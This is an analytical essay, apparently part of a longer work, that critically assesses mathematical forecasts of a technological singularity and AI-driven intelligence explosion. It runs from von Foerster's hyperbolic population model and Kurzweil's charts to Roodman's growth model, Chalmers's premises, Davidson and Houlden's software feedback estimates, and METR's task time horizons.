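Hyperbolic growth also seems to describe only three unusual centuries of the two thousand years of data offered in its support. For the year 1, von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people, while *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* uses an estimate of about 300 million for two thousand years ago. That paper also says the population took more than 1,600 years to double, whereas the formula has it growing fivefold over roughly that period. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) plots 1/*N* against time, so that hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line. It finds such a line only from about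 1700 to 2000, after a sudden change of pace near 1693. The line would reach zero, meaning an infinite population, in 2030.

### Why the feedback broke

Growth theorists usually describe the mechanism as a loop. More people have more ideas, those ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. For most of history, the last step worked roughly as Malthus described, because extra food let more children survive.

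That step stopped working as societies got richer. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the demographer Dean Spears says the population boom came mainly from keeping more children alive, not from having more of them. When nearly all children live to grow up, death rates have little room to fall, and parents usually choose smaller families. Women's education, work outside the home, contraception and city life all lowered births further. Output kept rising, but people spent it on things other than larger families.

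Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook temporary conditions for lasting ones. He adds that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic trends would similarly have expected today's population by the year 1000.

Von Foerster and his co-authors wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control like a thermostat that would hold the population steady, and calculated that this meant cutting the birth rate by about half. According to SciTechDaily, the global birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level. The paper would resemble Jonah's warning to Nineveh, which did not come true because people listened to it, only if it had caused this fall. But most parents who stopped at two children were not trying to prevent a mathematical singularity, and Spears thinks births would probably have fallen even without the coercive campaigns that overpopulation fears inspired in China and India.

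### Kurzweil's countdown

Kurzweil extended the idea of feedback from population to all of evolution and technology. He set out his law of accelerating returns in a 2001 essay and in *The Singularity Is Near*. Each stage builds on the methods of the last, he argued, so progress grows exponentially, and in some cases the exponential rate also rises.

Kurzweil's best evidence is a graph of how much computing a dollar buys, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to chips. Engineers can check those figures. However, an exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the graph contains no singularity, and Kurzweil had to pick a threshold. He chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he was writing.

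His "Countdown to Singularity" chart is a different kind of evidence. It plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each one happened, and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between milestones shrink from billions of years to a few decades or less towards the present.

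A forty-year-old could draw the same chart of her own life. She was born 40 years ago, started university 20 years ago, married 10 years ago, changed jobs 5 years ago, moved house two and a half years ago and went on a memorable holiday 15 months ago. Each gap is half as long as the one before, so the points make a straight line on logarithmic axes. The gaps shrink because she remembers recent years in more detail, not because her life is about to become infinitely eventful. If she drew the chart again at sixty, she would leave out the holiday, and the line would point to her sixtieth birthday.

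If each milestone in any such list is a fixed fraction 1/*r* as old as the one before, the gap after a milestone of age *T* is *T*(1 − 1/*r*). The logarithm of the gap then equals the logarithm of *T* plus a constant, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line with a slope of one. The line shows that the list gets denser towards the present at a steady rate, but it doesn't show whether history or the person making the list is responsible. In 2006 the technology writer Kevin Kelly similarly complained that a chart measured back from today will show the singularity as near whenever someone draws it.

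Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had picked convenient events, so he plotted fifteen lists by other people, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the editors of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and got much the same picture. That answers the charge but leaves the deeper problem, because all the list-makers were looking back from the late twentieth century and had learnt much the same history. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since other evidence shows that technology has changed much faster in the last two centuries than in the Stone Age, but the chart can't show how much of it is real.

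The physicist Theodore Modis, whose work on milestones Kurzweil drew on, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from this kind of data. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) he fitted both an exponential curve and an S-shaped (logistic) curve to thirteen sets of milestones. He preferred the logistic, which implied that complexity was already growing at its maximum rate and that its growth would slow from then on. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006) he objected that natural growth processes look exponential only in their early part. The two curves are hard to tell apart at that stage, because a quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling on a logistic curve is still growing at 90% of the exponential rate. The slowdown becomes obvious only around the halfway point.

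Kurzweil answers that each technology follows an S-curve, but a new one takes over when the old one flattens, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. That has been true of computing for a century. Modis, however, applies the S-curve to the whole series, and past handovers can't prove that another technology will always follow. A serious weakness of Modis's own method is that it has to assume all milestones are equally important in order to turn their spacing into a measure of complexity. Nobody knows how to compare the importance of the first mammals with that of the internet.

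The historian and sociologist Andrey Korotayev improved on the countdown chart by estimating the end date from the data instead of measuring time back from the present. In *The 21st Century Singularity and Its Big History Implications* (2018), he fitted hyperbolas to Kurzweil's milestones and to a separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. The first curve became infinite around 2029 and the second around 2027, both close to von Foerster's date.

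The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because both lists end in the late twentieth century with gaps of a few decades or less between the last entries, and a hyperbola through such points has to shoot upwards fairly soon afterwards. The curve's predictions are also hard to test. Panov estimated that each phase was about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. With an end date of 2027, this implies about three new turning points between 2000 and the end of 2025. An enthusiast could nominate the smartphone, deep learning and the chatbot, and a critic could reply that none of them compares with farming or the industrial revolution. Neither can show that the other is wrong without a rule, agreed in advance, for what counts as a turning point.

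Korotayev doesn't share Kurzweil's conclusion anyway. He sees the date as the point where the long acceleration gives way to a slowdown.

### Steps or a single curve?

World output is easier to define than a milestone, and it kept growing when births fell, but extrapolating its growth to date the singularity also works badly. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) shows that a hyperbolic curve fitted to world output up to 1973 becomes infinite on Saturday 23 July 2005. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that an estimated singularity in 2005 falls close to the 2008 financial crisis, and rightly calls this a coincidence.

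*Hyperbolic growth* lists how long the world economy took to double each time since the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years, and the next ones, up to 1975, took roughly 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. Most of the list looks like a hyperbola, but the end doesn't, because the doubling after 1975 took 20 years and the one after that took even longer.

The pattern also fits a series of exponential growth periods, each faster than the last. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) models two million years of world product as three such periods, based on hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew a few hundredfold in each period, and the growth rate rose about a hundredfold from one period to the next. A few hundredfold is only eight or nine doublings, and many of those have already happened in the industrial period. If growth in the next period is again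 a hundred times faster, the current doubling time of fifteen years would fall to about eight weeks.

Unlike the hyperbola, Hanson's model predicts steady growth within a mode, which is consistent with the last few decades, and it never becomes infinite. Its weakness is that it rests on only two past changes of mode, and those differ. By the doubling times Hanson gives elsewhere, the farming economy grew about 270 times faster than the hunting economy, but industry has so far grown only about 60 times faster than farming. Dividing industry's doubling time by those two factors gives a next doubling time of between about three weeks and three months. Hanson wrote that the data "weakly" suggest a new mode within a century, and his conclusion, as quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, begins with "if one takes seriously the model".

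Hanson (1998) had earlier been more specific, telling a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that the economy might move within about fifty years to a faster mode, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. That forecast can be checked in 2048, although Hanson said only that the change "may" happen and gave no probability. He has also told the story on a grander scale in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which offers a "postcard summary of life, the universe, and everything". The summary starts with the growth of the universe and then animal brains, neither of which helps to estimate how fast an economy can double, before it reaches the economy.

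### Roodman's model

The most thorough attempt to fit a single curve is *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), which used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the equation to allow for accidents of history, such as plagues and wars, and ran it thousands of times. He hoped this would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. But in the runs that started from 2019, the chance of never reaching it was one in 10⁶⁹. The median year for reaching it was 2047, give or take 16 years.

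He also explained why ordinary economic theory can produce such a curve. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of workers, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per generation. Each generation, it invests enough to increase each of the four by the amount of its output. After one generation it has two units of each. Doubling workers, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Each of the four then grows by 4, to 6, and output rises to 36. The next generation has 42 units of each and an output of 1,764. Output has multiplied by 4, then 9, then 49. If technology stays at one unit, output only doubles each generation, which is ordinary exponential growth.

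Few people who fit these curves expect anything to become infinite. Roodman points out that new inventions take time to spread, and a model with realistic time steps gives very large numbers but never infinite ones. When he added natural resources that the economy can use up, his simulated explosion turned into a collapse. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation that is accurate only while the feedback is weak, so it fails as the predicted date approaches. On this reading, a formula should not be used near its singularity.

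Roodman acknowledged that his model fits some periods badly. To test it, he repeatedly fitted it to the data up to some year and compared its predictions for the next date with what happened. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated histories, so the model failed to predict the industrial revolution. All four readings since 1990 were low compared with its predictions. The one-in-10⁶⁹ figure does not account for these errors because it assumes that the model is correct. For someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the model still describes the world, the model implies roughly a one-in-five chance of an explosion.

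The fit to the distant past also depends on poor data. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so economists estimate early output largely from population. Roodman's first figure, for 10,000 BCE, is four million people multiplied by $400 each. His curve therefore follows population for most of its twelve thousand years, as von Foerster's did. In the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who describes fitting such a model concedes that the data are so bad that "fancy math" may be no better than a verbal argument.

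Roodman also drew a smooth curve that becomes infinite in 2047. It takes world output from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037, an average growth rate of about 11% a year. The curve's slope implies growth of 8% or 9% in 2026, but actual growth has been closer to 3%. Since his full model includes random shocks, a few slow years don't refute it, but they continue the misfit he found after 1990. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) still gives a median of 2047. Roodman compares this with the more conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% or less, and argues that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than it explains constant growth.

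### Could AI workers restore the feedback?

Defenders of these models have a good answer to the recent slowdown. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that one theory explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the last 150 years in the richest countries. Growth sped up while societies turned extra output into extra people, and it stopped accelerating when birth rates fell. As *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains, if new ideas keep getting harder to find, the population has to grow just to keep economic growth steady.

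If AI can do the work of researchers and other workers, a society can again turn output into labour by building more machines, without waiting twenty-five years for a child to grow up and finish a degree. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) argues that the falling birth rate cancelled the singularity and that AI might bring it back by turning money into researchers.

This argument is much better than extending a trend in old data, because it includes a cause and the conditions that would have to hold. The machines would have to replace people in nearly all the work, since the tasks they can't do would limit the rest. If one tenth of the work still needed people, and machines did the other nine tenths instantly, production could speed up at most tenfold before the number of people limited it again. The machines would also have to bring in enough money to pay for more machines, including the chips and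 electricity. Their numbers would have to grow fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Roodman shows that growth can explode even when ideas get harder to find, but only if investment in finding them rises quickly enough.

If all this happened, it would show up in the growth figures. The shortest doubling of the world economy so far took about fifteen years, or 4.7% growth a year. A restored feedback should shorten the doubling time below that and then keep shortening it. Rapid progress in AI without faster growth would suggest that at least one link was still missing, or that the effect was spreading slowly.

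The argument weakens the case for the dates. Von Foerster and Roodman derived them from a past in which people did all the inventing, but when machines can take over that work depends on the machines. If AI replaced human researchers in 2030 in one possible world and in 2090 in another, both worlds could have the same record of output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and Roodman's method would give 2047 for both.

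## Can a takeoff be argued for without the story?

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rewrote Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Economists have since turned the most important premise into an equation with quantities that people can try to measure. Both are arguments for a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Neither depends on a curve fitted to the growth of the world economy or a story about where the universe is heading.

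### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
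3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers considered these timescales conservative, since many advocates of the singularity expected human-level AI within decades. He said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

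Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. The physicist Roger Penrose objects that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build machines that use those processes too. The philosopher John Searle objects that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by what a system does, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

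The second premise depends on whether people build the first AI with a method they can improve to get more intelligent systems. Chalmers calls such a method "extendible". Human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but he points out that doing it better wouldn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain has a similar drawback, because a more accurate simulation would only match the original person more closely. Machine learning is different, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, which helps his case.

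The third premise contains Good's idea. Suppose that each generation of machines can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, intelligence will have grown a hundredfold, which Chalmers uses as an example of a threshold for superintelligence. But if each gain leads to one only half as large (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence will never rise more than about 21% above its starting level. This is Yudkowsky's chain reaction with a *k* of one half. To rule it out, Chalmers needs his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

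Chalmers shows that the argument for a takeoff doesn't depend on there being a single thing called intelligence, which some people doubt. It requires an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where a good enough programmer can write a program that programs better still. That ability must also correlate with others that people care about. He finds this more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and says that each proposed correlation needs evidence.

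### Defeaters

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a government ban or a general loss of interest could do this. Chalmers does not define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would reduce the argument to the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

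He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide against building AI+, or AI+ might decide against building its successors because they weren't in its interests. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent AI+, the consensus was that it would not, since a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

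The clause makes the argument harder to test. Chalmers counts a shortage of resources as a possible defeater, but he admits that it could also mean that the ability was never there. If AI systems became brilliant at research and then stalled for lack of chips, his defenders could call the shortage a defeater, while his critics could say it showed that premise 3 was false. To avoid this, the two sides would have to agree beforehand on which shortages count as defeaters.

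Chalmers's premises, and his defence of them, contain no destiny, salvation or cosmic purpose. He leaves open whether a superintelligence would be good or bad. His defeaters also mean that people could prevent it, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil consider the transition inevitable. Chalmers did know the story, since he wrote the paper after an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit, and its later parts discuss immortality and uploading. But this is the harmless kind of influence that Kahane described, because a reader can check every step of the argument without reading those parts.

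The argument doesn't specify how fast a takeoff would be, so forty-nine generations could take a year or several centuries. Chalmers expects the later steps to be quick because AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain, but he gives no way to calculate how quick they would be.

### The growth model

Economists who study the question usually hold the number of computer chips fixed and ask how fast AI could improve its own software. Let *S* be the level of that software. *S* doubles when a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, or makes another improvement that is equally useful for research.

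A doubling of *S* has two effects on what comes next. It provides more research labour, which speeds up progress, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows progress down. Suppose that the extra labour makes research 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as fast, while the next doubling needs 2^0.2, or 1.15, times as much research. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 2^0.3, or 1.23. In general, if *g* is the gain (here 0.5) minus the loss (here 0.2), software grows at the proportional rate

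(1/*S*) × d*S*/d*t* = *cS*^*g*

where *c* is a constant that sets the starting pace. Each doubling takes 2^(−*g*) times as long as the one before. With *g* at 0.3, that is 0.81 times as long. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 4.9, the third 4.0 and the fourth 3.2. The whole infinite series adds up to 6/(1 − 0.81), or about 32 months when the factor isn't rounded.

If *g* is zero, every doubling takes 6 months and growth is exponential. If *g* is −0.3, the doublings take 6 months, then 7.4, then 9.1, and progress keeps slowing. AI would still be improving AI in all three cases. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats AI improving AI as one of many positive feedback loops and examines when such loops lead to accelerating growth. A savings account is also a loop,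 since interest earns interest, but at a fixed rate the money always takes the same time to double. Showing that AI can help build better AI therefore shows that there is a loop, but not that *g* is positive.

The equation has the same form as von Foerster's and is not credible near its end date for the same reason. In the worked example, software has doubled ten times after 28 months, and the next doubling takes about three weeks. After twenty doublings the next one takes three days, and after forty it takes about an hour. By then the software would have to be a trillion times more efficient than at the start. Researchers can't train and test a large model in an hour unless training has become far faster. A given piece of thinking must also require some minimum amount of computation. Davidson and his co-author Tom Houlden give the example that no software will ever make a basic calculator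 perform as well as a top human expert.

### Forethought's estimates

Writing for Forethought in 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that this kind of software feedback could plausibly produce accelerating progress. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how far that progress would go. They imagine that a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems of equal ability that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. The company then adds no chips and does not pause for safety checks.

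Their most important quantity, *r*, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. In the growth model, *r* is the gain divided by the loss, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1. They start with an estimate of 1.4 from the research group Epoch AI, which compared the number of computer-vision researchers with improvements in how efficiently vision models train. They then make five adjustments:

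- up to 2.8, because developers can use efficient training to make models more capable as well as cheaper
- up to 4, for improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning
- down to 3, because the computing power for experiments would no longer be growing
- down to 1.7, because researchers have been able to pick easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and the scale would now be fixed
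- down to 1.2, because returns will probably have worsened by the time AI can do all this.

Their range runs from a third of that figure to three times it, or 0.4 to 3.6. They also estimate how much doubling the number of AI researchers would speed up research. Researchers duplicate each other's work and have to share chips, so the middle assumption is a gain of only 0.3. The table combines that gain with three values of *r*.

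| Returns to research, *r* | Gain minus loss, *g* | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (low) | −0.45 | 1.37 times |
| 1.2 (middle) | 0.05 | 0.97 times |
| 3.6 (high) | 0.22 | 0.86 times |

The worked example, with a *g* of 0.3, was more favourable to an explosion than any of these. The middle row only just implies acceleration, and only because of one adjustment, the step from 1.4 to 2.8. That step is based on a judgement that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of the number of researchers. Toy experiments suggested about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity about 2.5. If it were worth only one doubling and everything else stayed the same, *r* would be 0.6.

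Davidson and Houlden also need a ceiling on software improvement, which they estimate at between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the level at full automation. Part of this estimate comes from comparing AI with people. They assume that training the AI researcher takes about 10²⁸ elementary calculations, whereas a human brain seems to use about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning, so people learn about ten thousand times more efficiently. The rest comes from possible improvements on human learning, such as living long enough to study for thousands of years. They say that this part involves "a fair amount of guesswork". In their model, *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling.

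With their middle values, most of the speed-up comes at once from the sudden arrival of so much labour, rather than building up as in a chain reaction. They assume that software now doubles about every three months and that full automation would immediately make progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling would take about 11 days. With a ceiling ten orders of magnitude away, their formula makes the doublings shorten slightly until the seventh, which takes about 10 days. After that they lengthen, and by the end of the year each takes more than a month. Software would double about 22 times in that year, which would have taken five and a half years at the recent rate. The feedback mostly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

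Other values in their ranges give both milder and more extreme results. After running simulations across these ranges, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of overall AI progress will happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress will. They don't expect a thirtyfold speed-up over a year without a major change in how AI works. They call the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the specific numbers.

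By the standard set out earlier, this is a forecast with a probability, a mechanism and a test, but no date. The period it covers begins only when a company fully automates its AI research. If that never happens, nobody can score the forecast.

### Do good ideas run out too quickly?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He denies that they would then improve fast enough, for long enough, to surpass people as far as people surpass mice. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders haven't supplied.

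Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The fish near the surface are easy to fool and get caught first, which leaves the deeper, shrewder ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drugs being approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. AI researchers might be faster or have better memories, but he says this wouldn't help, because the problem is that the remaining discoveries are harder to make.

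The growth model already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, through the loss in *g*, so the dispute is over the size of that effect. One of Thorstad's own examples suggests that it can be small. He reports that research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because the industry put in correspondingly more effort. An eighteenfold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about twenty-one times in those forty-three years. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors, which is an *r* of about 5. Even though ideas became much harder to find, progress would have sped up if the chips had been doing the research in proportion to their transistors.

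This means that falling research productivity, which almost everyone accepts, can't by itself rule out an explosion. It doesn't show that AI software has an *r* of 5, since drug research has evidently been far less rewarding and transistors are not a measure of intelligence.

Thorstad's objection does much more damage to the version of the argument in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's example, a system becomes easier to improve as it gets more intelligent. Its intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom justified the assumption that improvement gets easier by supposing that computers had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. But the effort wasn't constant, given the eighteenfold increase in chip research.

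Thorstad also doubts that computers become more intelligent in proportion to their hardware. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and he thinks few people would believe that. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear improvement.

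How bad that is depends on the scale. Chess players are rated in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. So if a player's rating rises linearly, their odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers pointed out that an argument that works on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail if the measure is rescaled, for example logarithmically. Davidson and Houlden avoid this problem by asking how many extra researchers an improvement is worth, instead of measuring intelligence. But Thorstad's worry then applies to that conversion, the adjustment that raised their estimate from 1.4 to 2.8.

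Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when good ideas were still easy to find. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. And the early computers couldn't design anything, so they aren't evidence about whether designers can build better designers.

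The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Davidson and Houlden's middle case is a large jump followed by a slowdown. Whether that jump is big enough to matter depends on how far above human researchers it leaves AI, which we can't determine from Thorstad's pond analogy or a value of *r*.

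### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power, or compute. If a company had 900 times as much research labour but the same chips, most of its new researchers might spend their time waiting to use them. Thorstad makes a similar point, that bottlenecks would hold back AI research just as tasks machines can't do would hold back the whole economy.

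Economists describe how well one input can replace another by its elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. In one common production function, with equal weight on labour *L* and compute *C*,

research output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes √(*LC*). The table shows what happens when labour rises 900-fold and compute stays the same.

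| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 2 (good substitutes) | 240 times |
| 1 | 30 times |
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | just under 2 times |

In the last row, no number of researchers could double the output. Once labour is plentiful, more of it adds almost nothing, so the gain in the growth model shrinks towards zero while the loss from ideas getting harder to find remains. *g* becomes negative, and progress slows until more chips become available.

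Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1 and say that this is an important assumption. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure it, using data on researchers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted all the compute available for research, they got an elasticity of about 2.6, which would make the shortage of chips a fairly minor problem. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, by measuring compute as the number of experiments a company could run at close to full scale, they got an elasticity near zero. The data are therefore consistent with either an explosion or a stall, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

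Each side has a plausible account of how research works. Those who expect a stall can argue that many ideas look good in a small model and fail in a large one. Defenders of the explosion reply that better researchers would waste fewer experiments, catch more bugs before running an experiment, and learn more from each result. Davidson and Houlden add that models have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of full-scale experiments has not been rising, yet software has still improved. But over those years researchers could run more small and medium-sized experiments each year, and in the scenario that increase would stop.

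Even with an elasticity of 1, whether a takeoff happens depends on how much compute contributes to research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a compute share of about two thirds. This cuts the effective returns to labour by a factor of about three, to below 1, so progress would slow down. But researchers interviewed by the *AI 2027* forecasting project thought they would work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That implies a share of less than a quarter, since a share of two thirds would slow them by 78%.

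The researchers were guessing about a situation none of them had faced, and people may well underestimate how much they depend on something they have always had. A company could test this by randomly assigning compute budgets to its teams and comparing their progress. The forum post proposes experiments like this, and studies of how much of the improvement in software has come from better data.

### Fast software in a slow world

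The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, factories gained surprisingly little from electric motors. The large gains came when owners reorganised their buildings, jobs and production around electric power.

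Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, making useful products, and the long process in which people and organisations adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit. Even after a new system passes an exam, a hospital can't rely on it for diagnoses until somebody works out how it fails with real patients and who is responsible when it does. Similarly, self-driving cars improved slowly because developers could learn about rare dangers only by putting cars on roads at a pace people would tolerate.

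The obvious reply is that a software explosion only requires a company to use its own product in its own research, not adoption in hospitals or on roads. The company's engineers are very willing users, and no regulator has to approve an improvement to a training algorithm. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the economic effects, but it wouldn't prevent the feedback from starting.

Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years without an obvious increase in the pace of real progress, and suggest that researchers crowd around the same popular ideas. If AI systems did the same, a company with 900 times the labour might get many variations on one approach. The growth model can also account for this. Davidson and Houlden already assume that 30 times as many researchers working in parallel get much less than 30 times as much done, and AI systems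 copied from a single model might duplicate each other's work even more than people do.

The objection is strongest against the weakest step in Chalmers's argument, the link between the self-improving ability and all the others. An AI system could become extraordinarily good at AI research, where a computer can often check the results within hours or days, and remain mediocre at running a business or negotiating a treaty, where the results take years and nobody can repeat the experiment. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He answers that a brilliant designer of AI wouldn't need the other abilities itself, because it could design systems that have them. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that such systems still have to learn from events in the world, at the pace those events happen. Chalmers's answer works well for abilities that a system can practise in simulation, such as chess, and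 much less well for those that nobody knows how to simulate realistically.

An economist could accept both arguments. AI software might make several years' progress in a few months while most offices carried on much as before. Whether this counted as a takeoff would depend on how much cooperation the improved systems needed from people to have large effects, which is far less for writing malicious software than for building a power station.

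### The quantities that would decide it

If *r* is above 1 with the supply of chips held fixed, progress accelerates at first, and if *r* is below 1, progress slows. Past data can't quite measure *r* with chips held fixed, because compute and research staff grew together. Researchers would learn more from watching one company add a lot of AI labour and few chips over a few years. If the time between software doublings kept shrinking, *r* would have to be above 1. A single jump in speed wouldn't show this, since automation would cause one even if *r* were 0.4.

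The elasticity between labour and compute determines whether an early acceleration can last. If it is clearly below 1, the feedback would stall without more chips, and progress would then be limited by how fast people, or machines, can build factories and power stations. A company could measure the elasticity now by assigning compute budgets at random, but only over the range of budgets it was willing to try. A result for ten times the labour might not hold for 900 times.

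How much anyone outside the company would notice depends on how closely ability at AI research is linked to other abilities. Researchers could measure this link by taking successive models that had improved at AI research and testing how much they had also improved at tasks they weren't trained for and that computers can't grade.

How long the process could go on depends on how far software is from its maximum efficiency. By Davidson and Houlden's figures, software could become a million times more efficient or ten million billion times more efficient, and no current experiment can distinguish between the two. The human brain shows that learning can be much more efficient than it is in today's AI, but nobody knows how far learning could exceed the brain's efficiency.

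## Is AI speeding up AI research enough for a takeoff?

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. This is the best evidence so far that Good's feedback loop has begun. But a feedback loop can speed up research once and then fade, so we can't tell from a doubling whether a takeoff will follow.

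### How long a task can AI complete?

METR also produces one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

To estimate it, METR needs tasks of very different lengths. No single test was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, so METR combined three, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One consists of 66 fragments of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another contains research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. METR records how long people need for each task, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

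chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% horizon, the value of *t* at which that chance is one half.

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, METR's first estimate of *h* was 4 hours 49 minutes. The horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a *b* of about 0.58. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds or less. A horizon of nearly five hours therefore doesn't mean that someone can give the model an afternoon's work and use the result without checking it.

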